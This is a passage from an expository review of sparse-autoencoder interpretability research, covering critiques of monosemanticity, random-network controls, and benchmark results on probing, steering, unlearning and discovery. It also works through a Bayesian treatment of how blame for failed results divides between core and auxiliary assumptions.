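Smith's next argument draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that a word's meaning lies in how people use it. A latent's meaning would similarly depend on what it does in the network, which may differ between circuits, the groups of connected components that carry out particular tasks. While studying how small models handle relative clauses, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But the texts that most strongly activated these latents across the whole dataset suggested something narrower. Anyone who relied on those texts would have misunderstood the latents' role in the circuit.

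Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction, from its content, which is what it represents. The word "bank" is one vehicle with at least two contents, and a direction could also have more than one. So a defender of monosemanticity needs to show more than that a latent always adds the same direction to the activation, whichever circuit uses it. It would be better to test whether the content stays the same, by changing the latent in many contexts and checking whether one description predicts all the effects. Smith's example shows that the top activating texts can be a poor guide to a latent's meaning, but not that a more general description, such as "plural noun", would fail.

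The last argument, which Smith took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that explaining abilities by features leads to a regress. Suppose someone explains a model's ability to recognise Arabic by saying that it has a feature for Arabic. We still need to know how the network computes this feature and how later layers use it. If the answer relies on another feature for Arabic, we have to explain that one too. These explanations have to end somewhere, so some of the network's abilities must come from mechanisms with no readable feature for what they achieve. Dennett held that a system can have knowledge tacitly, through the way it behaves, without representing it explicitly.

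The chain is harmless if each step is simpler than the one before, which is how Dennett answered a similar problem about the mind. A feature for Arabic could depend on features for individual letters, and each of those on a few weighted sums. Explanations in terms of features therefore need not be circular, but they could cover only part of the computation, and arithmetic would explain the rest.

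In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he had been too cautious and should have called the strong feature hypothesis wrong. He now thinks the regress probably always ruled out versions that include monosemanticity. He is also sceptical of the weaker claim that networks compute mainly with directions, whatever those directions mean, but considers it more defensible. He still thinks SAEs are useful as approximations for exploring and debugging models, but not as a way to find a network's true variables. The regress does seem to refute the claim that readable features explain a whole network, but many latents could still each have one readable meaning.

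### Readable latents in random transformers

Even a perfectly readable latent may reveal little about what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on the same models with random parameters. As a control, they also ran the trained models after replacing each occurrence of a token with a new random vector. For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents, and the team scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

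In many settings, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, while the control did little better than guessing. The gap between random and trained networks was larger in the smallest models.

The control suggests that an SAE can give a word its own latent even in a random network, because the word enters as the same vector each time and the random weights preserve enough of that vector. One such latent responded to "trainers", whether the word meant people, equipment or sports shoes. Its automated description mentioned people who train others but omitted shoes. The latent's activity is easy to predict, although the network has learned nothing about coaching or footwear.

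Other researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the scoring method. Latents for single words are the easiest to describe, so an SAE can get a high average score without any abstract latents. Bricken and colleagues had tried a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. They found many latents for single words but couldn't find convincing meanings for the rest. Their automated scores did distinguish the random model from the trained one.

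Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In the random networks, latents that responded to a wider range of tokens tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to many tokens and still had good descriptions. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores can fail to show what more SAEs learn from trained networks, not that SAEs learn nothing more from them.

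The results from random networks therefore undercut high average scores as evidence for recovery, as do the near-equal scores Korznikov and colleagues obtained from random baselines. These results show that readable latents are easy to get, which doesn't contradict monosemanticity. Some measures better distinguish trained SAEs from random baselines. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested several measures on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. One existing monosemanticity score barely distinguished trained SAEs from an untrained SAE or from random activations. The paper's own measures, which match latents to annotated concepts, fell sharply for both of these controls.

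### One meaning or a useful approximation

Templeton and colleagues put readability ahead of their numerical measures, but different uses of SAEs require different degrees of it. Someone who wants to show that a model is not being deceptive needs latents that are sensitive as well as specific. If a latent for deception missed as much as the neuroscience latent in the table above, its failure to activate would be almost no evidence of honesty. For exploration, specificity matters more. A researcher who notices an unexpected latent can check its description by other means, and a wrong description only wastes time.

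Readability seems to matter even less for steering, in which researchers amplify a latent to change a model's behaviour. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 90 SAEs on three language models and found a rank correlation of 0.30 between interpretability and steering success. Ignoring ties, the more readable of two SAEs was also better at steering about 65% of the time. When the researchers selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence about the next token, steering improved and the correlation disappeared. These figures compare average scores for whole SAEs, and a user who wants a particular effect still needs some idea of what each latent does.

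Williams and colleagues would judge any decomposition by how well it helps people understand, predict and change a network, not by whether it matches the network's one true structure. By that standard, a latent with a rough description can be valuable if its users know how often the description fails. This position is easier to defend than strict monosemanticity, but it removes a reason to prefer latents to other tools, because a dense probe can also be a useful approximation even if it hasn't found one of the network's own features.

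## The tests on practical tasks: probing, steering and unlearning

In the first three months of 2025, three groups published large tests of whether SAEs are more useful than simpler tools, and the simpler tools usually performed better.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported testing SAEs on a task that matters for safety, detecting when a user's request to a chat model has a harmful purpose. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already let researchers do something that was hard with existing tools.

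The team was most interested in requests unlike those in the training data, because they expected SAEs to have an advantage there. A dense probe can use any pattern that separates the training examples, including accidental ones. A classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to rely on accidental patterns.

They trained classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B on about 4,000 requests. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are text meant to get round the model's safety training, and some of the harmless ones quoted harmful text for an innocent purpose. They tested the classifiers on another 3,850 requests from different datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent purposes that were absent from the training data. They measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random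 harmful request higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

- A dense probe scored 1.0 on the training data and at least 0.999 on the new kinds of request.
- The best single latent did much worse and could not even fit the training data.
- About 20 latents together fitted the training data and did well on new requests of the same kinds, but were distinctly worse than the dense probe on the new kinds.
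- A dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions lost only 0.002 on familiar kinds of request but 0.048 on new ones.

The last loss means the classifier ranked about one pair in twenty wrongly, compared with at most one in a thousand for the probe on the original activations. A limit on the number of latents can't explain the loss, because the reconstruction includes every active latent, so the reconstruction itself was missing some of the useful information.

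The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on the wrong data. The activations came from the chat model, but the text was ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, with no real conversations. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations closed about half of the gap to the dense probe, and training new SAEs on conversations alone did about as well. The loss from using reconstructions fell only from 0.048 to 0.039. Resetting some latents before fine-tuning made no clear difference, nor did adding the requests used to train the classifiers. Two methods of selecting latents gave similar results.

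Smith and colleagues listed four possible explanations:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not give a sparse classifier what it needs.
- The basic concepts may exist, but the SAE may have learned them imprecisely.
- The dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions, so the classifier has to approximate them with others.
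- The dictionary may represent misleading patterns just as well as relevant ones, so a classifier with few latents has no reason to prefer the relevant ones.

They guessed that several of these were true at once. If harmful intent has no simple expression in terms of latents, SAEs may be failing to isolate concepts that people need. Alternatively, the concept may be vague and depend on the labelers' values, though the dense probe's success would then be surprising. Imprecise or missing latents would instead be a reason to train better SAEs.

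The team gave up the belief that SAEs were a "magic bullet" that would make models easy to understand with a little more work. It no longer expected SAEs or closely related methods to transform interpretability soon, and thought they might never. It also lost confidence in its argument about sparse classifiers, and was unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe on new kinds of data. The team already thought current SAEs were far from finding a model's true concepts, and doubted that a true set of concepts exists.

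Smith and colleagues moved away from research on improving SAEs but kept them as a tool, especially for exploring puzzling behaviour. They based this decision on both this experiment and other negative results of the time, because they considered the experiment insufficient on its own.

### Probing under difficult conditions

A single dataset might happen to suit dense probes, so a comparison across many datasets is more informative. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They used activations from Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Each SAE classifier used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

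A researcher who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will sometimes find an advantage by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the best method for each task using validation data, then measured its performance on separate test data. They started with a set of ordinary methods, including logistic regression (the usual dense probe) and small neural networks, and tested whether adding SAE classifiers to the set improved the test score.

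With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to do better when training a dense probe is difficult, so they tried four harder conditions:

| Condition | What they changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | With and without SAEs in the set |
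| Unequal classes | Between 5% and 95% positive examples | With and without SAEs in the set |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE classifier against logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with altered test data, such as translations | One SAE classifier against logistic regression |

On average, SAEs brought no meaningful improvement in any of them. The procedure chose SAEs for up to 40 tasks at some settings, but they did no better on the test data than the methods they replaced. On shifted data, logistic regression usually did better than SAEs, as in the DeepMind study.

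A latent that seems right for a task can fail when the data changes. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", an SAE latent for that phrase had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Removing latents that seemed irrelevant to the task improved results slightly on some datasets, but the gain was much smaller than the loss from the distribution shift.

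SAEs with about 16,000 latents did roughly as well as those with a million. A higher L0 helped, as did giving the classifier more latents, though the main comparisons already used the highest L0 available. Across eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka, newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

However, the researchers used the same layer for every task, and they chose it because the baselines did best there. This could favour dense probes, which can combine many weak clues at a layer where the model has no clean feature for the concept, while a classifier with 16 latents has fewer to combine. All the SAE classifiers also used ordinary encoders rather than searching for each activation's best code.

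Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic had reported a more encouraging result in October 2024, with SAE classifiers slightly outperforming dense ones at detecting misuse of biology. They had taken each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach, the share of tasks on which SAEs beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the baseline use the whole prompt too, with a probe that learns how much weight to give each token, and the share fell to 8.7%, so some of the SAEs' apparent advantage had come from using more of the prompt.

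### Detecting and steering concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for detecting a concept and for steering a model to write about it, usually by adding a direction to the model's activations. They used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the automatic descriptions of latents in the Gemma Scope collection. A language model wrote examples containing each concept, and the detection test included sentences that used a related word in a different sense.

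Another language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and a single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. A method therefore can't score well by inserting the concept at the expense of fluency and following the instruction.

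The table shows averages over the four layers. Detection scores are AUCs.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: ask a model to find or include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA: fine-tune a small addition to the model's weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1: learn one direction for both tasks from labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means: average activation with the concept minus average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
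| SAE, using the latent whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, using the latent that best detects the concept in labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Dense probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The two SAE rows show that results depend heavily on how the latent is chosen. In detection, using labelled examples to choose it closed about nine-tenths of the gap to the dense probe. So in many cases the dictionary contained a latent that could detect the concept, but it wasn't the one whose description mentioned the concept. Wu and colleagues accepted that bad automatic descriptions were at least partly responsible for the SAEs' poor results. However, choosing latents this way requires the labelled examples that SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. With the same examples, a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

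A direction that identifies a concept in the input does not necessarily make the model write about that concept. Using a latent that was better at detection did not improve steering. The dense probe was an even clearer example, since it was among the best at detection but steered worse than the SAEs.

Prompting had an unusual advantage because these models had been trained to follow instructions, such as a request to include a topic. Difference in means, which only subtracts one average from another, had no such advantage, but it still beat the SAEs on 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half.

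### Better ways to choose and use latents

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) proposed that researchers had been steering with the wrong latents. Some latents mainly respond to patterns in the input, while others mainly affect what the model writes next, and few do both strongly. To find latents that affect the output, they calculated which tokens each latent's direction most directly promotes, amplified the latent on a neutral prompt, and checked whether one of those tokens became likely. The method needs one run of the model per latent and no labelled examples.

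One latent that responded to the word "primary" scored almost zero on this test. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Another latent, which promoted the word "hair", scored 0.81. Amplifying it to the right degree produced coherent sentences about a girl's hair.

The next table compares their steering scores on Gemma-2-9B with those from AxBench.

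| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE in the new study, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE in the new study, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Choosing latents by their effects helps, but it explains only part of the improvement. At layer 31, about three quarters of the gain was present before any filtering, so it must have come from other differences between the two studies. The filter also removes concepts whose latents fail the test, while the AxBench averages for other methods include every concept. Even with that advantage, the SAEs scored less than half as well as prompting at layer 31.

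Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied to AxBench more directly in *Steering LLMs?*, replacing the automatic descriptions of latents with labels that people had written. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag each post with its topics. A latent received a tag as its label if it was active in most posts with that tag and in few others. They kept only tags with enough posts for a reliable match, filtered the latents by their effect on the output, and steered with the 50 best matches.

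On several forums, the SAEs steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. They came close to prompting on the rating for including the concept. Randomly chosen latents with their old automatic descriptions did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had found. The latents that Jørgensen and Hansen selected did better than random ones even under their old descriptions, so the improvement came partly from the choice of latents, not only from better labels.

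The comparison with LoRA is uncertain because LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts rather than the forum tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on those concepts, perhaps because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe using a separate steering strength for each latent as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report tuning the strength for each concept as well. The language model that rated the responses also sometimes gave a concept score of 0 to text that clearly matched the concept.

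Filtering by effect on the output made only a modest difference. SAEs with an L0 of about 10 steered about as well as less sparse ones. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering as controlled damage to the model and doubt that it is useful in products, but they value it as a test of labels. If amplifying a latent makes the model write about baseball, the label "baseball" is not just an accident of the dataset.

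Other work also treats the choice of latent as the weak point. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are often not the best for steering it. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that the similarity of a latent's direction to its neighbours' partly predicts how strongly one has to amplify it, though less well in later layers.

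Unlearning means removing knowledge from a model without harming its other abilities. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this with hazardous biology. Setting the relevant latents to zero did nothing, so the researchers set them to large negative values whenever they activated. This removed about as much knowledge as RMU, a fine-tuning method, but with similar or larger side effects. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, intervened only if an unusually large share of a prompt's tokens activated such latents. On questions that the original model always answered correctly, accuracy fell to 29.6% (guessing would give 25%), compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for the earlier SAE method. All three methods kept about 99% of the model's accuracy on unrelated subjects.

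### Discovering unknown concepts

All these tasks begin with a concept that the researcher has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this explains the mixed record of SAEs. The concept is an input in detection, steering and unlearning, but in other tasks it is the output, as when someone asks which topics make readers click on a headline. A concept of this second kind counts as "unknown" even if the researcher is familiar with it. They may know what surprise is, for instance, without knowing that it predicts clicks.

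Their main examples come from two earlier projects. Rajiv Movva and colleagues used an SAE to generate hypotheses about what predicts a measured outcome, such as clicks on headlines. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models or from asking a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders to study a model writing a rhyming couplet. A latent for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model had written the second, which ended in "rabbit". Interventions then confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme.

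Peng and colleagues also point out that low sensitivity does less harm in discovery than in detection. A latent that responds to only some of the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but if its activity predicts clicks, the researcher can label every headline as being about protests or not and check whether the topic itself predicts clicks.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides more evidence for this view. Its co-authors include Smith and Neel Nanda, from the DeepMind team behind the negative results. Jiang, Sun and colleagues ran documents through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest value that each of an SAE's 65,536 latents reached in each document. The documents could come from any source, including other models, because the aim was to study the text, not Llama.

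In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with odd combinations of properties, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found the combinations. A language model that read the documents in batches found them only for some orderings of the documents. In another experiment, they compared the answers of different chat models and looked for latents that were active more often for one model than for the rest. A language model judged whether each proposed difference was real. The SAE method found larger differences than methods using only language models, which cost two to eight times as much. It found, for example, that Grok-4 was more likely than nine other models to point out ambiguities in a question. They also found that maths questions in a certain format made the model Tulu 3 add "I hope it is correct" to its answers, which it had learned to do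 from its training data.

The same ability helps researchers find faults in their datasets. In an early version of the DeepMind study, one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless requests included questions, so a classifier could have used punctuation to tell the two apart. The team removed such clues before the final comparison. This also helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned them and done worse on new data.

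Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known dataset had marked as grammatical. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences from the dataset, and the models' majority vote disagreed with the dataset's label on 25% of them. On the mislabelled sentences, this one latent was more accurate than logistic regression or a classifier with 128 latents. In another dataset, a punctuation latent led them to discover that AI-written text usually ended with a full stop and human text with a space.

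But after using SAEs to find both problems, they found them with logistic regression too. They ran the dense probe over a large collection of ordinary text, looked at where it responded most strongly, and found mainly punctuation. The SAE was more convenient because tools for reading its latents already existed. It might also reveal several problems in a dataset, whereas a dense probe gives only one direction, which mostly reflects the strongest pattern.

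Some SAE successes involve known concepts, so the division between discovering concepts and acting on known ones isn't strict. Muhamed and colleagues' unlearning method starts with a named subject. Jiang and colleagues also tested searches for documents with a stated property, and SAEs matched or beat ordinary text embeddings. Peng and colleagues drew the division more sharply in 2025, associating success with discovery and failure with acting on known concepts. In their 2026 version, they say that results on known concepts are improving and claim only that SAEs are especially useful for discovery.

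The evidence for discovery is also newer than the evidence against SAEs in probing. Jiang and colleagues had to build their own baselines for comparing datasets by adapting earlier methods based on language models. Kantamneni and colleagues repeatedly saw promising SAE results shrink when they improved the baseline. Nobody has yet tested discovery on anything like their 113 tasks.

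## From a failed task to a false commitment: how the blame divides

A poor result on a practical task can count against the core of the SAE programme only by way of an argument. For classification, the argument runs like this:

1. If the core is true and the auxiliary assumptions are adequate, an SAE's latents match the network's features.
2. If the latents match the features, a classifier that uses a few of them should do at least as well as a dense probe on new kinds of data.
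3. Classifiers that used a few latents did worse.
4. Therefore the core is false or at least one auxiliary assumption failed.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion doesn't identify the culprit, and each of the premises is open to question.

### From a true core to matching latents

Whether the first step holds depends on what the core includes. Anyone who wants SAEs to explain a network counts recovery of its features as a core commitment, which makes the step true almost by definition. If the core is only linearity and superposition, the step holds only if the auxiliary assumptions guarantee that training finds the features, and often they don't. When Korznikov and colleagues built activations from linear features in superposition, three of four SAE designs recovered almost none of the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who also worked only with linear features, remark that a badly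 chosen L0 is enough to make SAEs go wrong, even without non-linear features.

If "adequate" means "whatever it takes for the latents to match", no result could count against the first step. The word has to refer to conditions that someone could check separately, such as a large enough dictionary, a suitable L0 and training text that contains the concept. But researchers keep finding conditions that nobody had thought to list.

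*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes a recent example. Many language models produce a few enormous values, called massive activations, at certain tokens. These can make a single direction account for up to 99.9% of the variance in the activations, so an SAE that reconstructs that direction scores well even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction held about 99.89% of the variance, and the SAE reconstructed it almost perfectly. The SAE missed 33% of the remaining 0.11%, but this was only about 0.04% of the total, so it appeared to explain 99.96% of the variance.

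The dominant direction also affects which latents an SAE learns. A TopK SAE can build the direction from one latent or from several whose other components cancel out, and different training runs learn different sets. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in another run. Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back to the output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The share of all latents that reappeared stayed between 44% and 68%, so most of the general instability has some other cause.

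Massive activations probably don't explain the failures on practical tasks, because most of those tests used Gemma 2 models, which were the least affected of the ten that Delisle and Tan examined. But the discovery shows that nobody can be sure they have listed every auxiliary assumption, even for measures as basic as the variation an SAE explains.

### From matching latents to a better classifier

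To explain their result, Smith and colleagues distinguished three things a classifier can learn: noise peculiar to its training examples, misleading patterns that hold throughout the original datasets but not elsewhere, and the true signal. Both kinds of classifier did almost perfectly on fresh examples from the original datasets, so noise wasn't the problem. The sparse classifiers must therefore have relied more on misleading patterns or captured less of the signal. They had expected the opposite because they assumed harmful intent was a simple combination of a few features, such as danger, violence and the typical wording of jailbreaks.

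Without that assumption, a sparse classifier can lose even if the SAE is perfect. Suppose a model has 100 features for particular kinds of harm, such as poison or fraud, and no feature for harm in general. Each harmful request activates exactly one of these features at strength 1, and harmless requests activate none. The features are equally common, their directions are orthogonal, and the SAE has recovered all of them.

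- A classifier limited to 20 latents detects 20% of harmful requests and can't tell the other 80% from harmless ones. Its AUC is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.
- A dense probe can use the sum of all 100 directions. It reads 1 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one, so its AUC is 1.

In this example, the dense probe succeeds even though the model has no single feature for the concept. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that such a feature exists, and a sparse classifier's poor performance is weak evidence that the SAE missed one.

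This can't be the whole explanation of the DeepMind result, because a dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on new kinds of request. In the example, such a probe would do no worse. The comparison with reconstructions is the better test of the SAE, because it doesn't depend on how many features make up the concept.

### A defence of the core

Barin-Pacela and colleagues defend sparse coding by arguing for a stronger claim than the second step. They predict that, under superposition, a dense probe should fail on new combinations of features, while a classifier built on a good sparse code should not.

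The three features at 120 degrees in a plane, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), show why. The task is to detect whether a_1, the strength of feature 1, is above 0.5. The training data contain features 1 and 2 together or 2 and 3 together, while the test data contain 1 and 3 together.

1. For an activation (x, y), let the probe compute x + 0.58y. This equals a_1 when features 1 and 2 are present, and −a_3 when 2 and 3 are present. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe gets every training example right.
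2. When features 1 and 3 are present, the same probe reads a_1 − a_3. If a_1 = 0.9 and a_3 = 0.6, it reads 0.3 and wrongly concludes that feature 1 is weak.
3. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses three quarters of the test cases in which a_1 is above 0.5.
4. A search for the sparsest code that uses the true directions returns (0.9, 0, 0.6), which gives the right answer.

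The team tested this on artificial activations with 50 to 10,000 features, ten of them active at a time. In the training data, feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list, and in the test data only with features from the second half. They compared SAEs with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for each activation's code separately in many small steps. When FISTA was given the true directions, a classifier using its codes got about 97% of the new combinations right, regardless of the number of features. When FISTA had to learn the dictionary, the classifier got 92% right with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a dense probe.

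Experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest that the failures of SAEs come from the dictionary, although their introduction attributes them to "a brittle, amortised encoder". To separate the two, they kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The table shows how well the resulting codes correlated with the features' true strengths.

| Dictionary | Method of finding the code | Correlation |
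|---|---|---|
| Learned by the SAE | SAE encoder | about 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by the SAE | FISTA | about the same |
| Learned by alternating between codes and directions | FISTA | about 0.75–0.95 |
| True directions | FISTA | about 0.95 |

The SAEs' encoders were also poor. With 5,000 features, a TopK SAE activated the right number of latents, but only about 3% of them were the right ones. A better encoder could not make up for wrong directions, though. With only 100 features, TopK learned good directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, but its results at this size vary a lot between the paper's experiments.

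The failures with thousands of features are weaker evidence against SAE training than the results for 100 features. The team trained on 5,000 activations with ten active features each, so in the test with 5,000 features, each feature appeared only about ten times. The team's own method of learning the dictionary also failed in that test. SAEs for language models train on millions or billions of activations. With 100 features, the alternative method reached a correlation of 0.98 with 1,000 examples, while ReLU SAEs levelled off at around 0.4 even with 100,000.

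These experiments show that SAEs can fail even when the features are linear, sparse and in superposition. They can't show that a language model's features have these properties, because the researchers built the properties into the data. Blaming the dictionary for a failure also protects the claims of linearity and superposition better than it protects the claim of recovery, because recovery means finding the right dictionary.

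On real activations, where nobody knows the true directions, the team could only compare classifiers. Across eight tasks on Gemma-2-2B, classifiers that used FISTA codes averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for dense probes. On Pythia-70M, FISTA reached 92.4%, while the SAE and the dense probe both reached 92.2%. Sparse coding without an ordinary encoder is therefore practical at this scale, and slightly more accurate. But the test texts came from the same sources as the training texts, so these results don't show how well the methods handle new combinations of concepts. The team acknowledges that no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts in natural text.

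The DeepMind test comes fairly close, and its result went against the prediction. Its new requests combined harmful text with unfamiliar jailbreaks or unfamiliar innocent purposes, such as repeating the text in capital letters or listing synonyms for its key words. A dense probe that recognised harmful intent partly by what usually accompanies it should have done badly on these requests, but the dense probe in the test was almost perfect.

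One possible reason is that the artificial activations were much more crowded. The experiments with 100 features had ten active features in 47 dimensions, so the interference in a single reading was about √(10/47), or 0.46 for features at full strength. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, it would be about 0.16. Smith and colleagues also suspected that the model gathers information about harmful content at the token that ends the user's turn, which would make that information easier to read. The theory is therefore compatible with a dense probe working well for one important concept. But in that case superposition gave the SAE no advantage over the probe on this task, and the defence explains only why the SAE did badly.

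### Benchmarks as auxiliary assumptions

Even the observation that SAEs did worse assumes that the benchmark measures what its users think it does. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. He repeated them on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked them as SAEs trained and, where possible, applied them to artificial activations with 16,384 known features.

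Two of the six measures failed basic checks. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male, and tests whether switching off the latents for gender removes the bias. A perfect SAE, constructed from the true features, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether switching off the latents for one profession harms the classifier for that profession more than the classifiers for others. At its usual setting, its scores had a rank correlation of −0.03 with the recovery of true features. With 500 latents switched off, scores on both measures fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse.

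The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing based on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. Its scores for one SAE varied by only about 0.2% between seeds. On artificial activations, sparse probing scores also rose with recovery, with a rank correlation of 0.76 for classifiers that used four latents to detect single features. This correlation is some evidence for the second step of the argument, at least for concepts that are features. The negative results on probing therefore came from the best of these measures.

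Sparse probing is less useful for telling good SAEs apart. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across these SAEs. An SAE can evidently pass this test with only rough versions of the features. So when a probe on 16 latents does badly on a language model, the concept may not be a feature at all, or the dictionary may lack it entirely.

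Small differences between SAEs were the hardest to detect. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each on Gemma-2-2B. Of 34 scores, only seven distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. A researcher who changes one auxiliary assumption to see whether it was at fault needs a score that can detect the improvement, and most of these scores can't.

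### Dorling's calculation

In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling proposed dividing the blame with Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. His example was a failed prediction about the Moon's acceleration. Astronomers had derived the prediction from Newton's theory and the assumption that tidal friction was too weak to matter. Dorling gave the theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6. He supposed that the observed value was 50 times as likely if friction mattered as if friction didn't matter and Newton's theory was false. After the failure, the theory still had a probability of 0.897, while the assumption had fallen to 0.003. Mayo (1996) works through the example in full in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*.

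The same method works for SAEs, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose the core has a prior probability of 0.8 and the auxiliary assumptions have a 0.4 probability of all being adequate, independently of the core. The SAE has a 0.1 chance of failing at its task if both hold, and a 0.8 chance otherwise.

1. Both hold, and the SAE fails anyway: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.032.
2. The core is true, the auxiliaries are inadequate, and the SAE fails: 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.384.
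3. The core is false, the auxiliaries are adequate, and the SAE fails: 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.064.
4. Neither holds, and the SAE fails: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.096.

The total probability of failure is 0.576. The core is true in the first two cases, so its probability after a failure is 0.416/0.576, or 0.72. The auxiliaries are adequate in the first and third cases, so the probability that they are adequate after a failure is 0.096/0.576, or 0.17. The failure therefore lowers the core's probability by a tenth and the auxiliaries' by more than half.

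If the auxiliaries start at 0.9 instead, the same failure lowers the core from 0.8 to 0.46 and the auxiliaries only to 0.73. So two people equally confident in the core can reasonably draw very different conclusions from one experiment if they disagree about how well the researchers trained the SAE.

A low starting probability for the auxiliaries is easy to justify, because it is the probability that all of them are true. Four independent assumptions that each have a probability of 0.8 have only a 0.41 chance of all being true, and unlisted assumptions reduce this further. Gershman (2018) argues similarly in *How to never be wrong* that people can rationally keep a belief despite contrary evidence, because some of the blame falls on auxiliary hypotheses.

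### Strevens's refinement

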